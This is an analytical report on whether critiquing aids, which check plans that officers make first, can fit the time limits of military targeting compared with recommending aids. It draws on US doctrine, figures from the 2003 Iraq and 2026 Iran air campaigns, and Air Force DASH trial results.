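# The time cost of critiquing aids in fast military targeting

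## Recommending aids, critiquing aids and the targeting process

Military targeting means deciding what to strike, in what order and with which weapons. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's shared manual for the American armed forces, describes matching each target to a suitable response as part of this work. To make the match, a planner has to know which aircraft are near, what they carry, how much fuel they have left and which buildings close to the target are off limits. Computers help because they can search this information much faster than a person can.

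A *recommending aid* is software that produces a plan first, which people then accept, change or reject. With a *critiquing aid*, or critic, people make the plan and the software lists possible faults in it. Officers call the plan a *course of action* (COA), which might set out which aircraft strike which targets, and when. Critics are often used with a rule of *planning first*, under which people commit to their own plan before the aid shows them anything. The rule can also apply to a recommending aid, which then hides its plan until people have written down theirs.

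### One launcher, two cells

In an invented case, a drone crew spots a truck-mounted missile launcher beside a village road. Nobody had planned to strike it that day, and the crew expects it to drive off soon. The *time window*, which runs from when a target is found to the last moment a strike is still useful, has already opened. A cell, a small team of officers at the air headquarters, has to plan a strike and get it approved.

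Suppose the cell has a recommending aid.

1. The software collects the launcher's position, the aircraft within reach, their weapons and fuel, and the places that the force may not hit. (People wait.)
2. The software produces a plan: two jets already in the air, one guided bomb each, an approach from the north. (People wait.)
3. The officers read the plan and judge it. (People spend *review time*.)
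4. If they find a fault, they repair the plan or make another. (People spend *correction time*.)
5. The officer with the authority to do so approves the strike. (People spend approval time.)

Now give the same launcher to a cell that plans first and has a critic.

1. The officers study the same information. (People spend planning time.)
2. They choose the aircraft, the weapon, the approach and the moment, and commit to that plan. (People spend planning time.)
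3. They enter the plan in a form that the software can read. (People spend time here too, unless they built the plan on the software's own screens.)
4. The software checks the plan and displays possible faults. (People wait.)
5. The officers read the criticisms and decide which of them are right. (People spend time judging the critique.)
6. They repair whatever needs repair. (People spend correction time.)
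7. The officer with the authority approves the strike. (People spend approval time.)

The cell with the recommending aid looks faster because nobody in it has to build a plan. How much faster depends partly on what reviewing the aid's plan involves. An officer who wants to know whether the northern approach is good may have to work out the alternatives, which is itself planning.

The comparison also depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a clinic opened last month in a farmhouse near the road, and nobody has added it to the list of protected places. The recommended plan puts the farmhouse inside the blast. If a reviewing officer notices an ambulance in the drone video, the cell loses some minutes replanning. If nobody notices, the cell quickly approves the strike with the error still in the plan. The critiquing aid would also miss the clinic, because it checks plans against the same out-of-date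 list. The officers in the second cell studied the ground before they saw any answer, but they may or may not have spotted the ambulance. The critiquing aid is more useful for other faults. If the officers forgot that friendly artillery is firing through the jets' airspace, a simple check can catch the mistake at once.

*Overreliance* means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. An officer who approves every plan from an aid that is always right has not overrelied on it, so overreliance can be observed only when the aid errs. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which wastes time and may produce a worse plan. Officers can overrely on a critiquing aid too, by treating an empty list of faults as proof that the plan is sound.

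Overreliance distorts measurements of speed that stop at approval. An officer who accepts a bad plan in ten seconds looks quicker than a colleague who takes four minutes to find the fault in it. A *missed fault* is an error that neither the people nor the aid caught before the strike. Any time lost to it comes after approval, so it isn't counted. Advocates of planning first hope that people who already have their own answer will examine someone else's more closely. Experiments are needed to test whether they do and how much time it takes.

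### Where critics came from

Critics predate the current interest in military AI. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, defined them as programs that take a problem statement and the user's proposed solution as inputs and produce a critique of that solution. Their everyday examples were spell-checkers and grammar checkers, which can review a memo but not write one, though they did not count the spell-checker as an *expert* critic because it only looks words up in a table. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for Canada's defence research agency, distinguished critics by their use of the user's solution as an input. Expert systems, the kind of program that critics were a reaction to, take only the problem and return an answer.

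Irandoust gives two reasons why critiquing aids were invented. Expert systems need a complete and accurate description of the problem, so they fail on cases their makers did not foresee. They also leave users to accept or reject a solution that they had no part in making and may not fully understand. In principle, critiquing aids avoid both problems because they can check part of a solution with partial knowledge, and because the user produces the solution.

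Neither reason for this design concerns speed. Most of the programs on Irandoust's list served unhurried work, such as laying out kitchens or placing antennas on warships, though one, TraumaTIQ, dealt with treating injured patients. Irandoust also describes a model by Ramachandran and Wilkins for critiquing in time-critical settings where priorities shift as events unfold, so the idea of a fast critic is not new.

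Critics differ in how they find faults. A comparative critic works out its own solution and reports where the user's differs. In the launcher case it would produce a complete strike plan, which makes it a recommending aid that does not show its recommendation. An analytical critic produces no plan and checks the officers' plan against rules about whether the jets have enough fuel, whether the blast reaches a protected building, and whether anyone else is using the airspace. Irandoust warns that comparative critics do badly where several quite different solutions are all acceptable, and cites researchers who count military work among such areas. Comparative critics may also lead users to make their plans more like the program's, which would bring back some of the problems with recommending aids.

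Silverman and Wenig explain that some critics wait for a finished solution, while others interrupt during the work. An interrupting critic could do part of its checking while the officers are still planning, so the seven steps above need not run one after another. But interruptions also interfere with the officers' work, and Irandoust expects more interference from analytical critics than from comparative ones.

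Every critic needs a model of the errors it is to detect. Someone has to write that model beforehand, and the critic will not report a fault outside it. Silverman and Wenig thought critics ideal where users can already produce their own solutions to a recurring problem. A targeting cell that cannot finish a plan before the launcher leaves has at most a partial plan to give a critic, though Irandoust's definition allows a partial result as input.

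### Deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive targeting

Whether a cell can finish a plan depends a good deal on when it learned of the target, and US doctrine divides targeting on this basis. *Deliberate targeting* covers targets that planners knew about early enough to include in a plan. In air operations, the plan becomes an air tasking order, which normally assigns missions for a 24-hour period. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, detailed work on each order generally begins 72 hours before that period starts. *Dynamic targeting* covers targets that the force finds or chooses too late for this cycle, such as the launcher.

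A bridge can become a dynamic target if it suddenly becomes important, and planners can deal with most mobile targets deliberately. The U.S. Air Force therefore calls it a mistake to assume, as people tend to, that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting for vehicles.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also recognise a mixed case, *on-call targets*, for which planners prepare the strike in advance without fixing a time. If analysts had expected launchers on that stretch of road, planners could have chosen the aircraft, weapon and approach days earlier, and the cell would only have had to confirm that those decisions still held. The strike itself would still follow the short timeline of dynamic targeting, but a critic could have reviewed the plan beforehand without time pressure.

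A *time-sensitive target* is one that a commander has ruled must be struck at once, because it is dangerous or will soon be gone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve this ruling to the joint force commander, who heads the whole operation and accepts a higher risk by making it. Their examples are a ship that has just been detected carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, and a wanted enemy leader who has just been located. The launcher is therefore not officially time-sensitive just because its engine is running. The U.S. Air Force concedes that officers also use the label for targets that are important but not urgent, such as an enemy headquarters, so a strike record marked "time-sensitive" is weak evidence that the strike was urgent.

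### The six steps, and where the plan comes in

US forces break dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the launcher case, they go roughly like this. The drone crew *finds* something that might be a launcher. Analysts *fix* it by confirming what it is, determining its exact position and estimating how long it will stay open to attack. Sensors then *track* it, and if they lose it, the crew has to fix it again or even find it again. In the *target* step, the cell decides what to do and gets approval. The jets *engage*. Analysts *assess* the result and may recommend another strike. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has a seventh step, exploit, between engage and assess.

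Staff develop the plan in the fourth of the six steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have them confirm that the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims, match weapons to it, estimate the damage to civilians, clear the airspace, draw up options and choose one. The U.S. Air Force says this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.

Both kinds of aid belong mainly to the planning step, and neither speeds up finding, fixing or tracking. Those earlier steps have already used up part of the window by the time planning starts. Staff can recover some of that time by running steps in parallel and working on options while analysts are still confirming the target. In some cases there may be hardly any planning for software to help with. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an armed aircraft with its own sensors can sometimes complete the first five steps on its own, with much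 less coordination.

The U.S. Air Force says that dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of its steps, not their substance. The standards are the same, but there is less time to meet them. In its doctrine, the Air Force acknowledges that crews may attack with less thought given to fuse settings or the direction of attack, with weapons that are not the best for the job, or without the usual support against air defences. An analytical critic could look for some of these faults. But the planning that most needs a check also has the least time for one, which is the main reason to doubt that critics can work outside deliberate targeting.

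On paper, deliberate targeting is the normal route and dynamic targeting handles the exceptions. But in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, the retired US brigadier general Mark Odom writes that army divisions in repeated exercises set their deliberate plan aside on the day and found and struck targets dynamically. He adds that divisions do not keep separate damage records for the two processes, so they cannot tell which one produced a given result. This is one officer's account of exercises, but it is a reason not to treat dynamic targeting as a minor exception. Little is publicly known about how targeting cells spend their minutes, because the US services restrict the distribution of their detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022).

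Is critiquing feasible only for deliberate targeting, where planners have days, or can some form of it fit into the time available for a dynamic target? Is a recommending aid still fast after including the time people spend finding and correcting its errors?

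## How much time a target allows

A targeting cell can be short of time for three different reasons. The target may be about to leave, like the launcher beside the village road (the target's clock). An enemy weapon may be about to hit something the force wants to protect (the threat clock). Or a commander may want several hundred targets struck by tomorrow night (the commander's clock). Officials and journalists tend to call all three "speed", but the difference matters a lot for a critiquing aid. A commander who wants more strikes per day can add staff or accept fewer strikes, but cannot make a launcher stay parked.

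### One decision and a day's decisions

A time window limits a single decision's *latency*, the time it takes from start to finish, while a daily quota limits how many hours of work each plan can get. The two limits can differ greatly. For example, each air tasking order takes about three days to prepare, but a new one comes out daily because planners work on about three at once.

Two sums describe the limits:

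- Time left for planning = window − time to identify the target − time to get approval − time for the weapon to arrive
- Staff time per plan = planners × hours each works in a day ÷ plans needed that day

A cell of 20 planners who each work 12 hours and have to produce 300 plans a day can spend 48 minutes of one person's time on each plan. If checking a plan with a critic takes another 12 minutes of someone's time, the cell needs 25 planners, which is an ordinary staffing problem. But if a launcher will be gone in 15 minutes and making the plan takes all 15, five extra planners do not give the cell time to check the plan before the launcher leaves.

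Extra people can speed up a single decision a little, since one officer can clear the airspace while another picks the bomb. But nobody can read a critique of a plan until the plan exists. Extra people help more when targets appear close together in time. If ten launchers appear in the same half hour and the cell can plan for only two at once, most of the time available to strike the last few passes before planning for them starts. A second cell would get to some of them in time.

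Commanders do add staff to support the daily rate. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a list of figures that the air commander's staff compiled in the closing days of the invasion of Iraq, shows that the air operations centre grew from 672 people before the war to 1,966 on 21 March 2003. Only about 43 percent of them had formal training for such a centre, so the expansion meant some loss of skill.

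### The target's clock

The same list gives unusually detailed public figures on fleeting targets for the 720 hours from 19 March to 18 April 2003. Commanders limited time-sensitive targets in that war to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Coalition aircraft flew 156 missions against them, of which 102 concerned weapons of mass destruction, 50 leaders and 4 terrorists. Aircraft already in the air flew another 686 missions against dynamic targets, which the staff described as highly mobile or otherwise important. The total was 842 missions in 30 days, or about 28 a day.

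Later accounts kept the figure of 686 but changed the unit from missions. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) reported 686 aircraft with changed missions, and Air Force Magazine (2003) reported 686 targets. The three versions are not equivalent, because a mission can involve several aircraft and more than one target.

These 842 missions are a poor guide to how many targets in the war were fleeting, though they better reflect how many of those the air headquarters handled as special cases. The coalition struck roughly 19,900 aim points in the same month. (An aim point is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and a large target can have several.) About 15,600 of them came under killbox interdiction and close air support, in which aircraft go to an assigned area, or to troops who need help, and strike what is there. Aircrews and ground controllers presumably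 picked many of these at short notice.

The tally also counts missions, so it doesn't show how long each target stayed in place or how many left before a plan was ready. The number that left matters for judging whether there is time to plan first, because those targets allowed too little time.

The times people quote for targeting rarely measure the same thing. In a Financial Times interview cited in Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, a defence technology expert recalled planners printing documents and waiting for senior commanders to approve them, which could take hours or even days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Cooper wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. He did not name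 the processes, but he can hardly have meant the whole path from sighting to strike, since he also wrote that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. A computer can list the aircraft within reach in seconds, but a person needs longer to properly weigh the danger to a nearby farmhouse.

The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes work by a US Army corps around 2023. Officers report that, in an exercise, they completed the approval and review of a sensitive target within two hours with the help of software tools. A launcher that leaves after 40 minutes would escape if its review took that long, whichever kind of aid the planners used. For a target that stays in place for a day, a critic that took ten minutes would add about 8 percent to the two hours.

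### The threat clock

When a launcher is driving away, a late strike misses a chance to hit it, though the force may find it again the next day. If the launcher is about to fire, a late strike may lead to deaths on the force's own side. Both deadlines often apply to the same vehicle, because the crew's next shot and its departure can be minutes apart.

Defenders have the least time once the weapon is in the air. A drone 90 kilometres from a base, flying at 180 kilometres an hour, leaves them half an hour. A missile covering the same distance at two kilometres a second leaves them 45 seconds. Air defence crews respond by shooting the weapon down, so there is no strike plan for an aid to critique. A targeting cell deals with the launcher before it fires, or before it fires again.

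The volume of fire can be very large. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, covers the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. It reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. By comparison, the U.S. Air Force counted 19 Iraqi surface-to-surface missile launches in the whole 2003 invasion.

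Good defences make a few minutes of delay less harmful. Some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90 percent of the drones and missiles that Iran fired at them. If defenders stop nine missiles in ten, one more missile fired while a cell checks its plan does, on average, a tenth of the harm it would do to an undefended base. The United States had not independently verified those rates, though, and the Gulf states were reportedly running low on interceptors, so defences could give a commander extra planning time only for a while.

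### The commander's clock in the 2026 Iran campaign

The most quoted figure for the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is more than 2,000 targets in four days. Singh took it from the Financial Times, which credited the Pentagon. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, attributes it to a US military statement of 4 March. The figure seems to come from a statement Cooper made that day. Rudaw, a news outlet in Iraqi Kurdistan, reported that he announced *nearly* 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, and CSIS's estimate of the operation's cost, *$3.7 Billion*, quotes him as saying "nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions". Unless the Pentagon issued a second figure, someone applied Cooper's "more than" to the targets instead of the munitions.

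Airwars notes that militaries variously publish counts of targets, strikes and munitions, and that no standard ratio connects them. One strike can release several bombs, and several strikes can hit one target. Cooper's numbers imply little more than one munition per target. CSIS gives about 1.5 for Iraq in 2003, where the Air Force was counting aim points. CENTCOM's "targets" in 2026 may well be closer to aim points than to whole bases or factories, and a single plan could cover several targets.

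CENTCOM announced running totals of the targets struck in Operation Epic Fury, which allow rough daily averages. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the first day's results at a press conference covered in New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. The three-day count is from Fox News' *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, the ten-day count from Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, and the count for 18 March from Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). The remaining counts are from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and, for 6 April, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

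| Point in the campaign | US targets struck so far | Rough daily average since the row above | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | New Kerala |
| 72 hours | over 1,700 | 350 | Fox News |
| Under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 260 | Rudaw |
| 10 days | over 5,000 | 510 | Mobility Engineering Technology |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 18 March | over 7,800 | 300 | Kurdistan24 |
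| 28 March | over 11,000 | 320 | CENTCOM |
| 6 April | over 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

CSIS estimated the other common figure, 300 to 500 targets a day, for the period after the tenth day, and news outlets such as Newsmax cite CSIS for it. The averages above are near the bottom of that range and fall below it by early April. These numbers all exclude Israel, which by CSIS's reading accounted for more than half of the roughly 15,000 targets the two countries had struck by day 14. LaPorta (2026), in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*, reported that the Pentagon dates the end of the operation to 5 May.

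Airwars found this pace well above that of any recent American or Israeli campaign. US forces declared just over 1,000 targets in 52 days in Yemen in 2025, a little under 20 a day, and Israel averaged around 480 a day in the first weeks of its war in Gaza. The comparison with 2003 depends on what counts as a target. The coalition then struck about 660 aim points a day for a month, or about 140 without killbox interdiction and close air support, whereas the United States averaged about 380 targets a day over 29 days in 2026. The 2026 campaign therefore ran at somewhere between half and nearly three times the pace of 2003.

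### What Maven's throughput figures count

Many accounts credit the 2026 pace to the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built around Palantir software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven gathers sensor data on one map, marks possible targets, and uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike them. Maven is a recommending aid when it ranks these options.

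According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day with them. The figures come from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* quotes an anonymous official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The official claimed a fivefold gain in targeting speed from language models, on top of a tenfold gain from object-recognition software.

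It is unclear whether "process" means marking an object in an image or carrying a target all the way to a finished strike plan, which take very different amounts of human work. It does not mean striking, because the largest American total for one day in the Iran campaign was a little over 1,000, a fifth of the claimed capacity, and aircraft and crews would have run out long before 5,000. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, and Newsmax only assumes that it played a central role. CSIS goes further, calling the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. According to Airwars, the US military itself said that the first 24 hours involved roughly double the firepower of the first 24 hours in 2003.

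Another much repeated claim is that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets with about 20 people, where the older cell drew on more than 2,000 (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). The larger figure may count the entire air operations centre, which had nearly 2,000 people in the 2003 tally and also compiled the daily target lists for the whole war. If so, the claim compares a cell with a headquarters. Probasco does not define "performance", and notes that details of a system in military use were not appropriate to publish.

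She also describes an Army ambition of 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour. That count includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it measures how fast people sort candidates more than how fast they plan strikes. Army leaders chose this rate as a goal, though they can argue that targets would impose it in a war against a large army, which would expose hundreds of vehicles at once. Iran in 2026 did not come close to testing that argument.

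### How much of the tempo was chosen

The first day of the campaign is the clearest case of a chosen tempo. Caine described it as the result of months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against those targets, and according to CSIS the forces were working through a list that CENTCOM had kept for a long time. Commanders had good reason to bunch the strikes, since an enemy who has warning hides its leaders and moves its launchers, but a critic could still have gone over every plan in the weeks before. There was time to check even in the case of the worst known error, the bombing of a school at Minab. Singh relays a former senior defence official's remark that the school may have been on target lists for years.

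In the following weeks the pace seems to have depended mostly on equipment. CSIS thinks that CENTCOM slowed after the first day to save missiles costing about $3.5 million each. The pace picked up between days 7 and 10, when weakened air defences let aircraft fly in with guided bombs costing under $100,000. Then it settled, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. On 10 March officials announced that the day's strikes would be the most intense so far, which they could not have done if the rate had depended on fleeting targets. Later that month Cooper marked the 10,000th target with a video, The Jerusalem Post reported, so the command evidently treated the count as a sign of progress.

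Some strikes had to be quick, such as those on mobile missile launchers, which CENTCOM showed in released footage. Outsiders cannot work out what share of the total these strikes made up, because CENTCOM's public sheets give no number for any kind of target except ships. The 2003 rate of 28 time-sensitive and dynamic missions a day allows only a very rough estimate. If each mission hit one target, even three times that rate in 2026 would have been less than a quarter of the daily average of targets hit.

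Choosing a fast tempo can still be wise. Iranian launches fell steeply after the first days as the strikes destroyed missiles and launchers, so a slower campaign might have meant more missiles landing on Gulf cities. That is a strong argument for hitting many targets in a week, but it has much less bearing on how long any one plan should take. A commander can keep the weekly total and still have each plan checked by assigning more people, if there are enough trained people.

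A high daily strike rate uses up the targets that planners prepared in advance. CSIS believes that the supply of new targets slowed as the original list ran out, since staff have to identify and validate each new target and plan an attack on it. Israel had the same problem earlier. Airwars cites reporting by the magazine +972 that the Israeli air force used to run out of targets of military value when it struck 100 to 200 a day, until an AI system began producing targets faster. Once the prepared list is gone, planners have to keep pace with the strikes, and each extra minute that a critiquing aid takes is multiplied by several hundred plans a day.

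### What is left for planning

For the launcher beside the road, extra staff are little help and the first of the two sums applies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts expect it to stay for 40 minutes after the drone crew first sees it. They take 10 minutes to confirm what it is and where, approval takes 5, and jets already in the air need 10 to get into position and release their bombs. That leaves 15 minutes to make a plan and check it. If identification took 10 minutes longer, only 5 would remain. If the jets had to take off from a distant base, no time would remain, which is presumably why the coalition in 2003 used airborne aircraft for its dynamic targets.

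An officer who starts planning as soon as the truck appears, without waiting for the analysts, has 25 minutes instead of 15. If the truck turns out to be carrying pipes, the cell has wasted some work.

Faster identification also gives planners more time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. This is a rough recollection, and it concerns intelligence analysis rather than strike planning. By those figures, analysts spent about 58 minutes of each hour collecting data and 2 analysing it. If software cut collection time to a tenth, they could spend four times as long on analysis and still finish in about 13 minutes.

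That saving comes from having the data in one place, not from the software proposing a plan, and a cell that plans first and then uses a critic could work from the same screen. Comparisons of Maven with the older, scattered systems therefore cannot show whether recommending is faster than critiquing, because they mix the effect of the recommendations with the effect of the shared map. Separating the two requires timing officers and software as they make plans from the same information, as the US Air Force has done in trials.

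## How fast people and machines produce strike plans

The US Air Force ran three of these trials in Las Vegas in 2025, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, several teams of programmers wrote tools for one kind of decision, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a radar screen, worked through simulated combat. The public results come from press releases and interviews, which don't include the number of plans or the identity of the judges who rated them.

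### DASH-1

The first trial, in April 2025, dealt with a step before strike planning, in which crews decide what they can and should do about something on the map, such as bombing it, rescuing it or resupplying it. Four companies and a team of Air Force coders built the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, as saying that average decision time fell sevenfold when people worked with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people had managed alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon described its errors as "on par with human error".

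The Air Force reported a sevenfold gain in speed but not the times, so the gain could be from 14 minutes to 2 or from 70 seconds to 10. Practice may explain part of it, because a mixed American and Canadian staff played one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. A second staff playing in the opposite order would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

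### Conflicting accounts of DASH-2

In July 2025, six companies and the Air Force coders built tools to choose the best available weapon system for an identified target. In the launcher case, this means picking the jets and bombs before anyone works out the approach or clears the airspace.

Three published reports describe the result differently. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is the official release. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* draws on a reporter's observation of part of the event and conversations with participants and Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the programme. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) relays what Major General Robert Claude, a member of the same programme, told reporters that September.

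| Who gave the figures | People | Software | Faults in the software's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release (Henley) | no time given | under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options | accuracy on par with people |
| Ohlund (DefenseScoop) | no time given | 16 times faster, 30 times as many options | about as frequent as human errors |
| Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a participant (DefenseScoop) | about 10 minutes | much faster | no comment |
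| Claude (Breaking Defense) | 3 COAs in about 16 minutes | 10 COAs in about 8 seconds | some plans not completely viable, faults subtle |

By Claude's numbers, the software was 120 times faster for the whole batch, or 400 times faster per COA. Ohlund said it was 16 times faster, which would cut a human time of 16 minutes to one minute, compared with Claude's eight seconds. Battle managers might have spent the extra time reading the software's list and choosing from it, but this is a guess, because Ohlund credited the speed to the machines. Claude also spoke of courses of action, although the official task was narrower, so his three COAs in 16 minutes may have been three choices of weapon instead of three complete strike plans.

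The two accounts of accuracy could both be true. If hurried people often choose badly, software can match them and still produce plans that would fail. But Claude raised the faults as a drawback of the faster tools, which would be odd if the staff's own plans were just as bad. He spoke for the programme and had no obvious reason to criticise the tools, so his account deserves at least as much weight as the release. He described errors such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, and Breaking Defense points out that people find subtle errors harder to catch than blatant ones.

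The only public percentage is for one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. Ohlund projected that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, which suggests that many of the faults had a common cause. If so, an officer using the unfixed tool would keep seeing the same mistake, and someone who missed it once could easily miss it every time.

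Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No officer can read 300 options for one target, so the tools ranked them. A targeting cell needs to know how often the top two or three are sound, but the published accuracy figures do not separate those from the rest.

### DASH-3

The third trial, in September 2025, came closest to the work of a targeting cell. American, Canadian and British personnel and seven software teams had to produce full courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling, timing and the suppression of air defences. Some problems were ordinary airstrikes, while others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift.

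According to the official release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce strike options, and only 48 percent of those options were viable and tactically valid. Software took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable. It is unclear whether the 19 minutes covered one option or several. If it covered three, as in Claude's account of DASH-2, each option took a little over six minutes.

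Ohlund listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately pushed the participants outside their normal training, with problems to solve in one hour. Most knew air operations but not the naval, space and electronic warfare parts, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They used unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data, and worked from a briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read.

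The software had the same briefing, but the company behind the 97 percent tool had prepared it by hand, cleaning up the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the program could use. The "under a minute" figure excludes that work. In a real war, the weapons data could be ready long beforehand, but a changed rule of engagement or a newly protected building would need the same manual preparation on the day.

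First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, told the Air Force that some of the AI outputs were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point. Her figure is an impression of how complete a plan was, while the 97 percent is the share of plans that passed, so the two don't conflict. An officer who receives an 80 percent solution still has to spend time finding what is wrong with it.

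### Results from 2026 and from other trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three DASH tasks in a larger trial called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and a week later completed five or six in that time with the software (Henley 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That is roughly ten minutes per tasking, apparently including whatever reading and choosing the team did. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, but it is probably a better guide to how long a crew needs than the ten seconds reported for software in DASH-2.

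The release gives no fault rates. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Another DASH followed in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes its task as building tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The Air Force timed the crews with and without the software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a laboratory official on how operators could see the measurements during the event, but the release does not include them.

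A much older experiment gives a more complete count of the human work. CADET was a program that turned a sketch of a brigade's attack into a detailed schedule of who does what and when. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), describing work from around 2002, reports that a human staff needed about 16 person-hours to produce such a schedule. CADET took less than 2 minutes, and a person then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing the result, so human work still made up about nine-tenths of the total time. Nine officers graded both sets of schedules for five scenarios and gave them nearly equal marks.

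*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) adds that the experimenters left out the time to enter the sketch into CADET, reasoning that a modern headquarters would already have it in digital form. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) calls the speed-up almost two orders of magnitude, though 16 hours against 0.4 is a factor of 40. These figures are also person-hours rather than elapsed time, so eight people dividing the 16 hours of work perfectly would finish in two. Most importantly, people had drawn the sketch in both cases, so CADET filled in the details of a plan they had already chosen, whereas the DASH-3 tools had to come up with the plan itself.

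There is less evidence about how people work with other recent systems. *COA-GPT* (2024) describes a language model that produces COAs within seconds, but compares it with other algorithms, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) presents a US Army prototype for small infantry units. The prototype is allowed up to six hours to return a result. It can also simulate a leader's own route, which is closer to critiquing than anything in the DASH trials. So far it has moved one simulated squad along a chosen path, and Corbett has left its effect on leaders' time for a later study.

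### What the DASH trials leave out

The headline times in DASH-2 and DASH-3 compare people making plans with software making plans. For an aid that recommends plans, these times cover only the steps in which people wait. The public summaries give no separate time for people to review the software's plans and repair the bad ones. The Air Force also didn't describe any run in which people made a plan and software looked for its faults. Such a run would have been a fairly small addition, since somebody already had to judge every human option to arrive at the 48 percent. The organisers could have given crews those judgements while the clock was running and timed the repairs.

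The two quality figures from DASH-3 are also poorly matched, because the 97 percent is for the best of seven teams' tools and the 48 percent is for people in general. The best human crew presumably did better than 48 percent, and the typical tool worse than 97, but neither number is public. Breaking Defense reports only that at least one tool made fewer errors than the people did. An air force can reasonably choose the best tool, so the 97 percent is still useful as a fair estimate of what good software can do on a well-prepared problem. It is a poor estimate of how much software in general improves on trained staff.

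Henley notes that the DASH simulations also did not fully include weather, and that organisers fed in events such as airfield closures by hand. Claude's example of a subtle fault was a sensor that did not suit the weather, so a high score in these simulations is weak evidence that the tools have stopped making that mistake.

Producing options is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making an executable plan. Cutting that step from 19 minutes to one saves 18 minutes, but the DASH-3 results do not show how long the other 12 steps take. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

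### What the 48 percent means for critiquing

In DASH-3, people took 19 minutes to produce plans, longer than the 15 minutes left for planning in the launcher example, and more than half of their options were faulty. These results look bad for designs in which people plan first, but the many faults also leave room for a critic to help. If 48 of every 100 human options were sound, a critic that caught half of the other 52 would flag 26 bad plans.

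The faults also seem easy for software to find. Ohlund attributed the poor human plans to people forgetting or misremembering facts from the briefing. An analytical critic can catch a misremembered missile range, for example, by looking up the number. Anyone who has prepared the data for a recommending tool has already done most of the preparation for such checks.

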